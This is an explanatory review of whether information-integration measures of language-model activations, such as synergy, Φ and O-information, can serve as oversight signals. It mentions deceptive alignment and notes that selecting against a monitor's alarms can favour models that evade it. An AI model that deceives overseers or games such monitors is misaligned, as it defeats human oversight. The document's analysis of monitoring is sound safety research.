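# Can information-integration measures of neural network activations be trusted as oversight signals?

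## What integration measures compute and what an oversight signal must do

Information-integration measures quantify how much information a system carries as a whole that its parts do not carry separately. Neuroscientists and consciousness researchers devised them for brains, and researchers now also compute them on artificial neural networks, including large language models. An oversight signal is a quantity that people compute from a model to decide whether to trust, inspect or stop it.

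Most oversight signals in use today come from behaviour. Developers give a model tasks and look at its answers. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how neural networks work, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that behavioural safety measures are inadequate against sophisticated failures such as deceptive alignment, where a model only appears to share its developers' aims. This is the usual reason for wanting a signal from inside the network. One common kind is a probe, a classifier that researchers train on labelled examples of a network's activations to detect a property such as deception. An integration score needs only recordings of the activations, without labels, which makes it attractive to anyone who does not know in advance what to look for.

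### Activations and the units that produce them

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each unit in a layer takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple function. The result is the unit's activation. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words). For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and every component reads from this list and adds its result to it. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes the stream as the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions. The stream's state after any layer is its starting state plus everything the components have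 added up to that point.

A layer contains two kinds of component. An attention head reads the stream at the current token and earlier ones, then carries forward an average of their contents, weighted by relevance. A feed-forward block works on one token at a time. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single feed-forward block with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them.

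The "parts" of a language model could therefore be single units, heads, experts or whole layers. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) used attention heads as the parts in models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, and experts in DeepSeek V2 Lite, by analogy with distinct brain regions. A head's output at each token is a vector, or list of numbers, which they reduced to its length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Each model wrote 100 tokens in reply to each prompt, so each head yielded a series of 100 lengths per prompt. They concede that using the length is a simplification. It is a large one, because two outputs that point in opposite directions have the same length but opposite effects on the rest of the model.

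### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty about the value of a variable. For a variable X that takes each value x with probability p(x), it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

and its unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a fair die about 2.58 bits, the logarithm of 6. A loaded die has less, because some outcomes are easier to guess.

Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable removes from the uncertainty about another:

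I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains after one learns Y. Suppose someone rolls the die out of sight and reports only whether the result is odd or even. Three faces remain possible, which leaves about 1.58 bits of uncertainty, so the report gave 1 bit of information about the roll.

*Measuring Integrated Information* (Mediano, Seth and Barrett, 2018) lists the properties that make mutual information useful. It is the same in both directions, is never negative, and cannot exceed the entropy of either variable. It also does not change under any one-to-one relabelling of the values. This last property helps with activations, which vary continuously, because multiplying every activation by ten changes the entropy given by the continuous formula but not the mutual information.

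### Synergy and redundancy in two gates

Mutual information relates two variables. With two sources and a target, we can also ask how the information about the target is distributed across the sources, and two logic gates show the extremes.

Synergy is information about a target that two sources provide together but neither provides alone. An example is the exclusive-or gate (XOR) with two independent fair coin flips, X₁ and X₂, as inputs, each written as 0 or 1. The target Y is 1 when the flips differ and 0 when they match. Y is 1 half the time, so its entropy is 1 bit. If X₁ is known to be 0, then Y equals X₂, but X₂ is still a fair coin flip, so the uncertainty about Y is still 1 bit. X₁ alone therefore supplies 0 bits about Y, and so does X₂ alone. Knowing both determines Y, so together they supply 1 bit, all of it synergy.

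If X₁, X₂ and Y all equal the result of the same fair coin flip, each source alone provides 1 bit about Y. Both together still provide only 1 bit, because the information is redundant. If X₁ equals Y but X₂ is constant, that bit is unique information from X₁.

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, used these cases to introduce partial information decomposition (PID), a scheme that splits the information that sources carry about a target into redundant, unique and synergistic parts. Write R for redundancy, U₁ and U₂ for the unique information in each source, and S for synergy. Then

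I(Y; X₁, X₂) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

I(Y; X₁) = R + U₁

I(Y; X₂) = R + U₂

An analyst can estimate the three quantities on the left from data. The right-hand sides contain four unknowns, so the equations do not determine them. What they do fix, as Barrett (2014), in *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing*, points out, is the difference between redundancy and synergy. Adding the second and third equations and subtracting the first gives

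I(Y; X₁) + I(Y; X₂) − I(Y; X₁, X₂) = R − S

This difference is the co-information. It is +1 bit for the copy and −1 bit for XOR, and every PID measure gives the same value for it. A value of zero can mean that the sources have neither redundancy nor synergy, or that they have equal amounts of both.

For the two gates above, requiring that no part be negative is enough to determine all four unknowns. It is not enough for the AND gate, where Y is 1 only if both coins are 1. Y has an entropy of 0.811 bits, and each coin alone provides 0.311 bits about Y. The equations allow any redundancy from 0 to 0.311 bits, with synergy rising alongside it from 0.189 to 0.5 bits, and more data would not narrow this range.

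Closing the gap takes a convention. The commonest in this literature is minimum mutual information (MMI), which sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two sources' information about the target:

R = min{ I(Y; X₁), I(Y; X₂) }

The other three parts follow from the equations.

| Gate | X₁ alone | X₂ alone | Both | Redundancy (MMI) | Synergy (MMI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
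| Copy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AND | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0.311 | 0.5 |

*All values in bits.*

Barrett proved that, for variables that follow a joint Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution and a target that is a single number, MMI is the only possible answer if redundancy and unique information depend solely on how each source relates to the target. Oddly, though, the weaker source never has any unique information under MMI, and the correlation between the sources does not affect their redundancy. This is why the AND gate has 0.311 bits of redundancy even when its inputs are two independent coins. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) states that outside the Gaussian case, MMI may be inappropriate and serves as an upper bound on redundancy. Since synergy equals redundancy minus a fixed co-information, MMI also gives the largest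 synergy that the equations permit. For the same AND gate, another definition that Riedl and Rosas work through gives 0.311 bits of synergy, compared with 0.5 under MMI.

A network that is writing text has no obvious outside target, so integrated information decomposition (ΦID) extends PID by using the system's own future states as the target. The sources are two units at one time step, and the target is the same two units at the next step. Information that is redundant, unique to either unit or synergistic at the first step can take any of those four forms at the next, which makes sixteen terms. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used two of them: synergy that is still synergy at the next token, and redundancy that is still redundancy. They computed both for every pair of heads, averaged each over all the pairs that contain a given head, ranked the heads on each average and subtracted one rank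 from the other. The resulting score only compares heads within one model, so it cannot show whether one model has more synergy than another. Riedl and Rosas note that scores built from pairs also miss information that only three or more units carry jointly.

### From brains to networks

These measures derive from neural complexity, which Tononi, Sporns and Edelman introduced in *A measure for brain complexity* (1994). They wanted one number to capture two opposing features of the brain, the specialisation of local areas and the coordinated activity of the whole. *Generalized decomposition of multivariate information* explains that neural complexity is low when all the elements are independent or when they all vary together. It peaks between these extremes, where small groups of elements look independent but the whole does not.

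Giulio Tononi then turned the idea into a theory of consciousness. In *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004), he asks what separates a person from a digital camera. A sensor with one million light detectors, each either on or off, has 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible states. But if a technician cut the chip into a million separate detectors, the camera would perform exactly as before, because no detector affects any other. Tononi proposes that consciousness corresponds to a system's capacity to integrate information, and he calls the amount Φ.

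To calculate this Φ, one divides a system into two parts, A and B, replaces A's outputs with random noise of maximum entropy, and measures how much information those outputs then carry about B's responses. One repeats this from B to A and adds the two results. The division with the smallest total, after adjusting for the size of the parts, is the minimum information partition, and Φ is its unadjusted total. Because of the noise, Φ measures everything A could do to B, including effects that never appear while the system runs undisturbed. *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems* (Balduzzi and Tononi, 2008) later defined a version for the state a system is in at a given moment.

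Nobody can inject noise into a patient's brain in every possible combination, so researchers devised versions that work from recordings of spontaneous activity. The simplest is whole-minus-sum Φ. It takes the information that a system's past carries about its present and subtracts the information that each part's past carries about that same part's present. Consider two units that each hold 0 or 1, with all starting states equally likely:

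- If each unit copies the other at every step, the whole predicts its next state perfectly (2 bits) while neither unit's own past predicts its own future (0 bits). Whole-minus-sum Φ is 2 bits.
- If each unit simply keeps its value, the whole again has 2 bits, but each part has 1 bit by itself, and Φ is 0.
- If both units always hold the same value and keep it, the whole has 1 bit and the parts have 1 bit each, so Φ is −1.

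A negative value makes little sense as an amount of integration, and Mediano and colleagues suggest reading it as net redundancy. They compared this formula with five related measures, and "Φ" in a paper may refer to any of several of them.

Doctors have had some success with measures loosely based on integrated information (Φ). Arsiwalla and Verschure (2018) describe one of these, the perturbational complexity index, in *Measuring the Complexity of Consciousness*. Researchers stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse and measure how far a compression algorithm can shrink the electrical response. The index distinguished wakefulness from sleep and anaesthesia. Arsiwalla and Verschure stress that such clinical indices do not strictly correspond to Φ, which has proved very hard to compute for realistic brains because the number of possible partitions grows extremely fast with the size of the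 system. The clinical results therefore give little support to Φ itself, and less to a Φ-like score on a language model.

Researchers apply these measures to neural networks for several reasons. The formulas refer only to probabilities, so the same calculation runs on brain scans and on activations, and Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues set out to compare the two. They also hope to find the components that matter most, so that developers can, for example, train those components or keep them when shrinking a model. Riedl and Rosas object that AI researchers often call a capability "emergent" or more than the sum of its parts without saying what would count against the description. With synergy as the criterion, data can refute such a claim. Networks are also convenient to study because an experimenter can record every unit, delete some and run the same input again.

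### Five tests of a trustworthy signal

None of those reasons yet justifies relying on the scores for oversight, which has stricter requirements than research. A signal that people can act on should pass five tests.

1. It tracks a named property. Somebody must be able to say what a high score means in terms an overseer cares about, and show that the score moves when that property does. Riedl and Rosas rank evidence on a ladder that climbs from detecting synergy to locating it, showing its effects by intervention, controlling it and finally predicting new cases. They also warn that a pattern involving many units at once does not prove that the underlying mechanism involves many units at once.

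2. It is stable under defensible analysis choices. Two competent analysts who examine the same model should reach the same verdict. By Riedl and Rosas's own account the theory does not dictate the parts, the target, the time step or the redundancy measure, and they ask researchers to report results under alternatives.

3. It separates cases that matter. Telling a trained network from a random one is no help to an overseer who already knows which is which. The useful contrasts are finer, such as a model that has learned a rule against one that has memorised the answers, or an honest reply against a deceptive reply on the same subject. Riedl and Rosas caution that units which merely vary more can look more synergistic, so a fair comparison needs normalised scores and a matched baseline of shuffled data for each condition.

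4. It adds to cheaper signals. An overseer can already read off the training loss, the size of the activations and the model's uncertainty about the next token, and can train a probe. An integration score has to improve decisions that take all of these into account. Riedl and Rosas accept that simpler measures, plain mutual information among them, are useful without a full decomposition.

5. It survives optimisation. Optimisation pressure is any training or selection that changes a score, whether or not the score is its target. A developer who throws away every version of a model that sets off an alarm is selecting for models that do not set it off, and some of those may be just as bad. The worry is practical, because Riedl and Rosas report that one score of emergence can already serve as a training objective. They also list everyday settings that shift the balance. Dropout, the practice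 of switching off random units during training, raises redundancy.

### Three uses

How hard these tests are to pass depends on what the signal is used for. They are easiest when it is used to monitor a model during training. The developer compares a network with earlier copies of itself, using the same prompts and code, so any arbitrary choice of parts or time step stays constant. A calculation that takes hours may be acceptable. The score would be useful if it showed a change before the loss or the test results did. However, optimisation is unavoidable in this use because training is an optimisation process.

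A monitor for a deployed model must quickly judge individual conversations, with inputs that the developer did not choose and that some users have designed to cause trouble. An average over many prompts, such as the one Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues report, describes the model as a whole and cannot flag a particular answer. They note that the mathematics allows scores for individual tokens but leave that to future work. Live monitoring is also where integration measures would find it hardest to compete with probes, which produce a score in a single step that takes little compute.

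Judging whether a system might be conscious is a different task, which bears more on how people ought to treat the system than on whether it is safe. No one has an independent answer to check the score against, so the judgment depends entirely on the theory that links the score to experience. Legg (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, combines degrees of belief in rival theories of consciousness with evidence about current language models, and the illustrative results range from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8 depending on the assumptions. Φ would matter a great deal to someone who accepts Tononi's theory and hardly at all to someone who thinks consciousness depends on behaviour or on the computation a system performs.

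There are three competing views of the scores. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues, along with Riedl and Rosas, hold that the scores reveal structure a network has learned. In the view derived from Tononi, integrated information is a property of physical causes, so a statistic of activations measures the wrong thing. Others doubt that there is any single quantity to monitor, and they can cite Mediano and colleagues, who found that no two of their six measures agreed consistently.

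## The case that synergy marks the working parts of a language model

The view that integration scores reveal learned structure rests mainly on one experiment, which Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues published in January 2026. They took its design from a 2022 neuroscience study, in which Andrea Luppi and colleagues measured synergy and redundancy between regions of the human brain. Redundancy dominated in regions for sensation and movement, and synergy in those linked to complex thought. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues looked for a similar division inside language models, then damaged and retrained the synergistic parts to see whether they contributed more to the models' performance.

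### How to calculate a synergy-redundancy rank

The experiment uses sixty prompts, ten in each of six categories: grammar correction, tagging parts of speech, arithmetic, common sense, creative thinking and emotional understanding. One prompt asks how many apples are left when someone with 15 gives away 5, and another asks for a poem about a journey through a desert. For each reply, every head or expert has a series of 100 output lengths, one for each new token. Transformers lack the natural clock that brains have, so treating each token as a time step is a choice, as Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge.

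A model with 300 heads has 44,850 pairs, and ΦID runs on every one. Only two of its sixteen terms enter the score.

- Persistent redundancy is information that both heads carry now and both still carry at the next token. Two units that always hold the same random bit, and keep it, have 1 bit of persistent redundancy.
- Persistent synergy is information that only the pair carries now and only the pair carries at the next token. Suppose two units take new random values at every step, except that they always match if they matched at the start and always differ if they differed. Neither unit's value predicts anything about the next step. Together they predict whether the next two values will match, which is 1 bit of persistent synergy.

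Under the MMI convention, persistent redundancy is the smallest of four numbers, which measure how much information each head's current value carries about its own next value and about the other head's next value. Persistent synergy is the pair's total predictive information minus the other fifteen terms.

After averaging over time, prompts and partners, each head's score is its synergy rank minus its redundancy rank. An invented model with four heads shows the effect:

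| Head | Synergy | Redundancy | Synergy rank | Redundancy rank | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.50 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.20 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Head A has the most synergy and head D the least, yet they get the same score. A high score means that a head has more synergy than expected from its redundancy, compared with the other heads. The differences between the two rankings add up to zero in any model, because both rankings use the same set of numbers. Even a network with random weights will therefore have some heads that count as synergistic and others as redundant, so only their arrangement is informative.

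### A pattern that forms during training

In Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek V2 Lite, the average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and low again near the output. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call the middle region a synergistic core and the rest a redundant periphery. This fits other research on transformers, which has found that early layers assemble tokens into words, middle layers do the more abstract work and late layers prepare the next token.

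The plot compares models of different sizes by rescaling each model's layer averages so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A model whose layers barely differ then fills the same range as one whose layers differ greatly. The plot therefore shows that the models' curves have a similar shape, but it doesn't show how much synergy any of the models has.

The hump in the middle could have been a by-product of the transformer design. The study tested this on Pythia-1B, whose developers released copies saved at many points in training. The earliest copies had no hump. It appeared gradually and then stabilised, although the architecture never changed. This is good evidence that learning produces the pattern, at least in this one fairly small model. These curves also use rescaled ranks, so they show the pattern forming but do not establish that the total amount of synergy grew.

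The heads can be treated as points in a network, with each pair's synergy as the strength of the link between them. A second network uses redundancy instead. The synergy network had higher global efficiency, meaning that short paths connect most points, while the redundancy network was more modular, with heads grouped into tight clusters. Luppi and colleagues had reported the same contrast in brains.

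### Damaging and retraining the core

None of this shows that the model uses the synergistic heads. To test this, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues switched heads off one after another, starting with the most synergistic, and compared the result with five runs in random order. They measured the change in the model's predictions with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. At each token, they gave the model with heads switched off the text that the intact model had written, so that early mistakes could not compound, and compared the two models' next-token probabilities. In all four models tested, removing heads in order of synergy changed the predictions more than removing them in random order.

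A changed prediction may be no worse than the original, so they also measured accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. They added random noise to the weights of the 25% most synergistic heads, of redundant heads or of randomly selected heads. Noise in the synergistic heads reduced accuracy by far the most, and noise in the redundant heads reduced it least. The theory predicts this result because a model can lose one of several heads that carry the same information with little harm, whereas synergistic information disappears as soon as any contributing head fails.

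The last experiment tried to improve a model instead of damaging it. It trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and let only half of the heads change: the most synergistic half, the most redundant half or a random half. Each version had five runs of 5,000 steps, and the best saved copy from the second half of each run was kept. Training the synergistic half gave the highest MATH accuracy, with a Hedges' g of about 1.4 over the random half and about 5.0 over the redundant half.

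Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread between runs. When runs barely differ from each other, a modest gain in accuracy can produce a very large g. With only five runs per group, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0 to 2.8 around a g of 1.4, so the advantage over random heads could be negligible or very large. The evidence for an advantage over redundant heads is much stronger.

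With supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions, the results did not differ significantly between the three halves. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues explain this by citing earlier findings that supervised training encourages memorisation, which could take place anywhere in the network, while reinforcement learning encourages general skills. They may be right, but the two experiments also used different training data, and the explanation came after the result. A direct test would be to train models both ways on the same problems and then measure their accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

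### Whether depth or size could explain the effects

Layer position may be a simpler explanation for much of this. The high-ranking heads are mostly in the middle layers, so switching them off first concentrates the damage there, while random removal spreads it evenly. If middle-layer heads matter more for any reason, the same gap will appear. Concentrated damage might also be worse in itself, because a layer that loses most of its heads has few left to compensate. The training experiment has the same problem, since the synergistic half is largely the middle of the model and the redundant half largely its two ends.

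In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that a layer's depth matters by itself. They skipped whole layers, without using any synergy score to choose them, and measured how much the later layers' contributions changed. Skipping middle layers generally caused the largest change. However, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues cite several studies in which developers removed middle layers with little loss of performance. They argue that those studies used tasks that need little integration of information. If so, the importance of depth varies with the task, and a depth effect would be strongest in an experiment on mathematics.

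A convincing control would pair each high-ranking head with a low-ranking one from the same layer and compare the damage from removing each. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues describe their comparison heads only as random. In a similar experiment, Zhang and colleagues partly controlled for depth by leaving the first and last layers alone, but they did not match their random order for depth either.

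A related concern is that high-ranking heads could happen to be the ones with large outputs. A head that writes large vectors into the residual stream contributes more to the result, so deleting it should do more harm. Zhang and colleagues standardised every series to have the same average and spread before computing the scores, but this does little to address the concern. The scores do not directly measure size, since multiplying a series by a constant leaves mutual information unchanged, and standardising the series does nothing to the heads that the experimenters then delete. Only a comparison between heads with similar output sizes would settle the matter.

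So the experiments show that the rank finds heads that matter, but not whether it does so better than a rule such as "take the middle third".

### Other studies from 2026

The closest thing to an independent replication comes from Zhang and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They recorded Qwen 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 models answering ten school mathematics questions, with replies of up to 2,048 tokens. They used the same two ΦID terms but subtracted the raw values instead of the ranks. In Gemma 3 12B, accuracy fell fastest when they removed the most synergistic heads first, more slowly when they removed heads in random order, and slowest when they started with redundant heads. Across all five models, removing synergistic heads did consistently more harm than removing redundant ones and "typically" more than removing random ones.

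The location of the synergistic heads was less consistent. In Qwen3-8B they clustered in the middle layers. In the 4B and 14B versions they began earlier, in Llama they alternated with redundant heads from layer to layer, and in Gemma the pattern was broad and noisy. When Zhang and colleagues measured the feed-forward blocks alone, they found a gradual change with depth instead of a hump. They treat all these profiles as support for a middle stage of abstract computation, and even say Llama's departure strengthens the case. A hypothesis that fits so many patterns predicts little more than low synergy in the very first and last layers. The replication also shares the original's most questionable choices, including reducing each head's output to its length, so it cannot show whether the result depends on them.

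They have separate evidence that middle layers handle abstract rules. They gave the models sequences such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which follow the same pattern in different words. A probe trained to recognise the pattern in one vocabulary transferred best to the other when it used the contributions of middle layers. This supports the interpretation of the core, though the method does not involve synergy. They are also more cautious about brains, and claim no biological equivalence. They reproduced the contrast between efficient and modular networks but did not rely on it, because it depends on how one constructs the graph.

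Other measures of synergy give partial support. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) examines groups of three attention heads in the first layer of two older models, GPT-2 and BERT, and finds them redundant. This is consistent with the claim that a model's outer layers are redundant, but results from the first layer can't be used to test the claim about the middle layers.

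Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, studied models that answer questions about images. The two sources were the image and the text, and the target was the model's answer. To follow the decomposition through the network, they converted each layer's state into a provisional answer. Synergy usually peaked in the middle-to-late layers and dipped, then jumped at the final layer, where the head-level studies find redundancy. These results are compatible because combining a picture with a question is different from two heads varying together over time. Where synergy appears therefore depends on which sources and target are chosen.

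A third approach defines synergy by the effects of altering parts of the model, instead of by observing the model as it runs. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) studies ten attention heads in GPT-2 that help it complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. Earlier research had worked out what these heads do. Ten heads have 1,024 possible combinations, few enough to test them all. The strongest synergy, 0.383, was between heads that detect repetition and heads that suppress the repeated name. The strongest redundancy, 0.226, was between two types of head that could substitute for each other. Three heads had almost no effect when altered one at a time, but contributed substantially in pairs.

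Experiments that disable heads one at a time can therefore miss the cooperation that synergy is supposed to capture. The ΦID rank could also fail to match causal cooperation. Two heads may vary together synergistically because both respond to the same features of the text, without either affecting what the other accomplishes. Riedl and Rosas note more generally that synergy in observations is not the same as synergy under intervention.

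### Emergence as a claim that data can refute

Riedl and Rosas build on this work to propose a more precise criterion for emergence, under which behaviour is emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about an outcome relevant to the task. Anyone who claims emergence must then specify the parts and the outcome, and the claim is false if the synergy is absent.

They describe three ways to check. The most rigorous asks whether some feature of the whole system carries information about the future that is unique with respect to the parts, which demands more data than large systems can usually supply. Another takes the median synergy over all pairs of parts. The most practical is the emergence criterion:

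Ψ = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(each part now; V next)

V is a feature of the whole, such as its average. For the two units whose values are random but always match or always differ, V can record whether they match. V then predicts itself perfectly (1 bit) and neither unit predicts it at all, so Ψ is 1. If ten units all store the same lasting bit and V is that bit, each unit predicts V perfectly, so Ψ is 1 − 10 = −9. The formula subtracts shared information once for every part that holds it, so a negative value does not rule out synergy elsewhere in the system, which is why Riedl and Rosas call it inconclusive. They also warn that when the subtracted sum is close to zero, a positive value reflects the chosen feature V and not synergy. The sum is also zero in the two-unit example, but the rule that links the units shows that their synergy is real.

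In one experiment, ten language-model agents each proposed a number, and the total had to match a hidden target. The agents learned only whether the group's total was too high or too low. The groups passed both the pairwise test and the Ψ test, but neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted which groups did well. Groups improved when they had both, apparently because the agents needed a common goal as well as different roles. Even in this evidence, which favours the measure, high synergy alone was not a sign of competence.

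The criterion excludes little on its own. The AND gate carries at least 0.3 bits of synergy under both definitions discussed earlier, and few people would call an AND gate emergent. Estimates from limited data also tend to be above zero even when the true value is zero. In practice, the criterion is a meaningful test only when a researcher compares the estimate with shuffled data and says in advance how large a difference would count. Riedl and Rosas specify in their guidelines that pairwise rankings of heads need such a comparison.

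The bigger difficulty is that the parts, target, timescale and redundancy measure are modelling choices, as Riedl and Rosas acknowledge. If a test on attention heads finds no synergy, a defender of the claim can switch to neurons or to a longer time step. A negative result therefore refutes the claim only for the choices the researcher fixed beforehand. They respond with a reporting checklist, in which they ask researchers for at least one alternative for most of these choices and for proof that the software gives correct answers on simple gates.

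The synergistic-core study meets this standard only in part. It covers both heads and experts, but uses only one time step and one way of measuring activation. It is also unclear which redundancy measure it used. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues give Williams and Beer's original formula, which takes the smaller contribution for each value of the target and then averages the results. Riedl and Rosas report that the study used MMI, which takes the smaller of the two totals. Fernando Rosas is an author of both papers, so the second is not an independent endorsement of the first.

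They nevertheless credit the study with evidence on every rung of their ladder:

| Rung | Evidence that Riedl and Rosas cite | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Pairwise synergy ranks | Whether shuffled data would look similar |
| Localise | Middle layers, in heads and experts | Whether feed-forward blocks follow the same pattern |
| Identify causally | Ablation of synergistic heads | Whether depth explains the damage |
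| Control | Reinforcement learning on synergistic heads | Whether the training changed the synergy |
| Predict | Four conjectures about language models | The result of most of the tests |

The fourth step looks the weakest, because the experimenters controlled which heads could learn and measured accuracy. They did not control synergy itself, which would mean raising or lowering it and observing how the behaviour changed.

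The conjectures are at least specific. One concerns the uneven abilities of language models, which can pass a bar exam but fail an easy puzzle. Some models, asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, recommend walking because they do not combine the short distance with the fact that the car has to be there. Riedl and Rosas predict that models will be less accurate on tasks that require more such combining, even when people find the tasks equally hard. Other conjectures concern instructions spread over several messages and the shift from memorising to generalising during training.

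Another prediction is that models trained to reason in writing will show less synergy at each step, since they can combine facts one after another in the text. The proposed measure, the synergy-redundancy rank, cannot test this as it stands, because the rank differences average zero in both a reasoning model and an ordinary one. A fair test would have to rank the heads of both models together or compare normalised amounts of synergy.

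### Whether a change in the score warns of anything

Ablation shows that a head matters by damaging it and observing a change in behaviour. That does not establish that a change in the score can reveal a problem nobody has noticed yet, which is what monitoring requires. A model that deceives its users presumably relies on its middle layers as much as an honest one does, and could have the same ranks. Neither Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues compared the scores for honest and deceptive answers, or for right and wrong ones.

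The vision-language results are closer to what an overseer would want, because the amount of synergy can differ between models. Across 26 models, Xiu and colleagues found that those with more synergy between image and text were more accurate on two benchmarks, with rank correlations of 0.75 and 0.74 (1 would mean an identical ordering). One of the benchmarks, POPE, tests whether a model hallucinates objects that are not in the picture. Xiu and colleagues calculate synergy without using the correct answers, so in principle their measure could flag a weak model before anyone had graded its answers.

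On the other two benchmarks the correlations were only 0.36 and 0.43, and one of those, Reefknot, also tests for hallucination. Co-information, which requires no convention about redundancy, did about as well as synergy on the first two benchmarks and better on one of the others. Synergy also doesn't reliably track changes in accuracy within a model family. From the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL to the 7-billion-parameter version, accuracy rose by 1.3% while synergy fell by 6.3%. Xiu and colleagues describe their measures as correlational.

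*MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads* (2026) provides the most direct link to a failure. It associates hallucination in models that handle images and text with shifts in the information that certain attention heads carry, and it corrects those shifts while the model runs. The paper estimates each head's synergy by comparing the head's behaviour under different combinations of input, but notes that this estimate is not true synergy and can be negative. Its "synergy heads" are those that remain after excluding heads that carry little information and heads that specialise in images or in text. This is a promising lead for detecting hallucination, but it uses a different signal from the one Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues measured.

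## The case that integration scores follow what a network is learning

A network changes most during training, so that is when an integration score is most likely to show something useful. Researchers use the term "progress measure" for a number that tracks what a network is learning. The most valuable progress measures change before test results do. To rely on one, a developer would also need to know in advance how large a change must be to matter, and whether it means the same thing in a different architecture.

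### Effective information and the loss

Effective information (EI) measures how much influence one layer of a network can have on the next. It is the quantity behind Tononi's original Φ, and Mattsson, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory*, adapted it to deep networks. For a layer L₁ that feeds a layer L₂,

EI = I(L₁; L₂), when L₁ takes random values with maximum entropy

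The experimenter sets every unit in L₁ independently at random, records how L₂ responds, sorts the activations into bins and calculates the mutual information between the two layers. Because the values are random, the mutual information can come only from the influence of L₁ on L₂ and does not depend on any dataset. If the network ran on real data, correlations in the data would also affect it.

EI is the difference between two terms:

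EI = sensitivity − degeneracy

Sensitivity adds up the information that each connection would transmit if it were the only one. Degeneracy is the part of that total that is lost because the connections overlap. Suppose two units, each set to 0 or 1 at random, feed a third unit that adds them. The sum is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼, so EI is 1.5 bits. Either input alone would transmit 1 bit, so the sensitivity is 2 bits and the degeneracy is 0.5 bits. The information is lost because a sum of 1 can come from either input being 1.

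Mattsson and colleagues also defined a form of integrated information for layers. It subtracts from EI the information that each input carries about each output while all the inputs vary. In the example, each input carries 0.5 bits about the sum, which leaves 0.5 bits that only the two inputs together provide. Like whole-minus-sum Φ, this measure can be negative.

The experimenters trained small networks on two tasks, three times each. One task was to identify iris flowers from four measurements, and the other was to recognise the handwritten digits 0 to 4 in images shrunk to 5 by 5 pixels. Effective information (EI) changed most when the loss fell most steeply. Hidden and output layers often gained sensitivity first and degeneracy later. The digit networks, which had the harder task, changed more in both sensitivity and degeneracy and developed more integrated information. When the experimenters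 added unnecessary layers, the sensitivity and degeneracy of those layers hardly changed.

EI therefore changed as the network learned, not beforehand. It was also mostly flat during overfitting, when a network keeps improving on its training data but not on new data, which is when a developer would want a warning. The study set no threshold and judged the match between EI and the loss by eye. The changes looked broadly similar with other activation functions, but nobody made a prediction from one architecture and tested it on another. The method, now mainly of historical interest, also required a lot of computation, with ten million random samples for each measurement of these tiny networks.

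### O-information and grokking

Grokking is generalisation that arrives long after memorisation. Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, describes how a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic often fits its training examples within a few hundred steps but needs thousands more to do well on new ones. During the wait, developers see little sign in the accuracy that anything is happening, so they would learn something new from an integration score that changed then.

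The best-known attempt to find one uses O-information, which Rosas and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying High-order Interdependencies via Multivariate Extensions of the Mutual Information* (2019). It gives the balance of redundancy over synergy in a group of n variables, without choosing any of them as the target:

Ω = (n − 2) H(all) + Σ [H(one variable) − H(all the others)]

The sum includes each variable once. The two inputs and the output of an XOR gate have 2 bits of entropy together, 1 bit each, and 2 bits in any pair, so Ω is 2 + 3 × (1 − 2) = −1 and synergy dominates. For three copies of one coin flip, Ω is 1 + 3 × (1 − 1) = +1, so redundancy dominates. With only two variables the terms always cancel, so Ω is informative only for three or more, as *Characterising directed and undirected metrics of high-order interdependence* (2024) confirms.

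Ω can be computed without choosing a definition of redundancy, but it measures only the balance between redundancy and synergy, so a fall in Ω can mean more synergy or less redundancy. Riedl and Rosas therefore ask researchers to report the total strength of the dependence alongside Ω.

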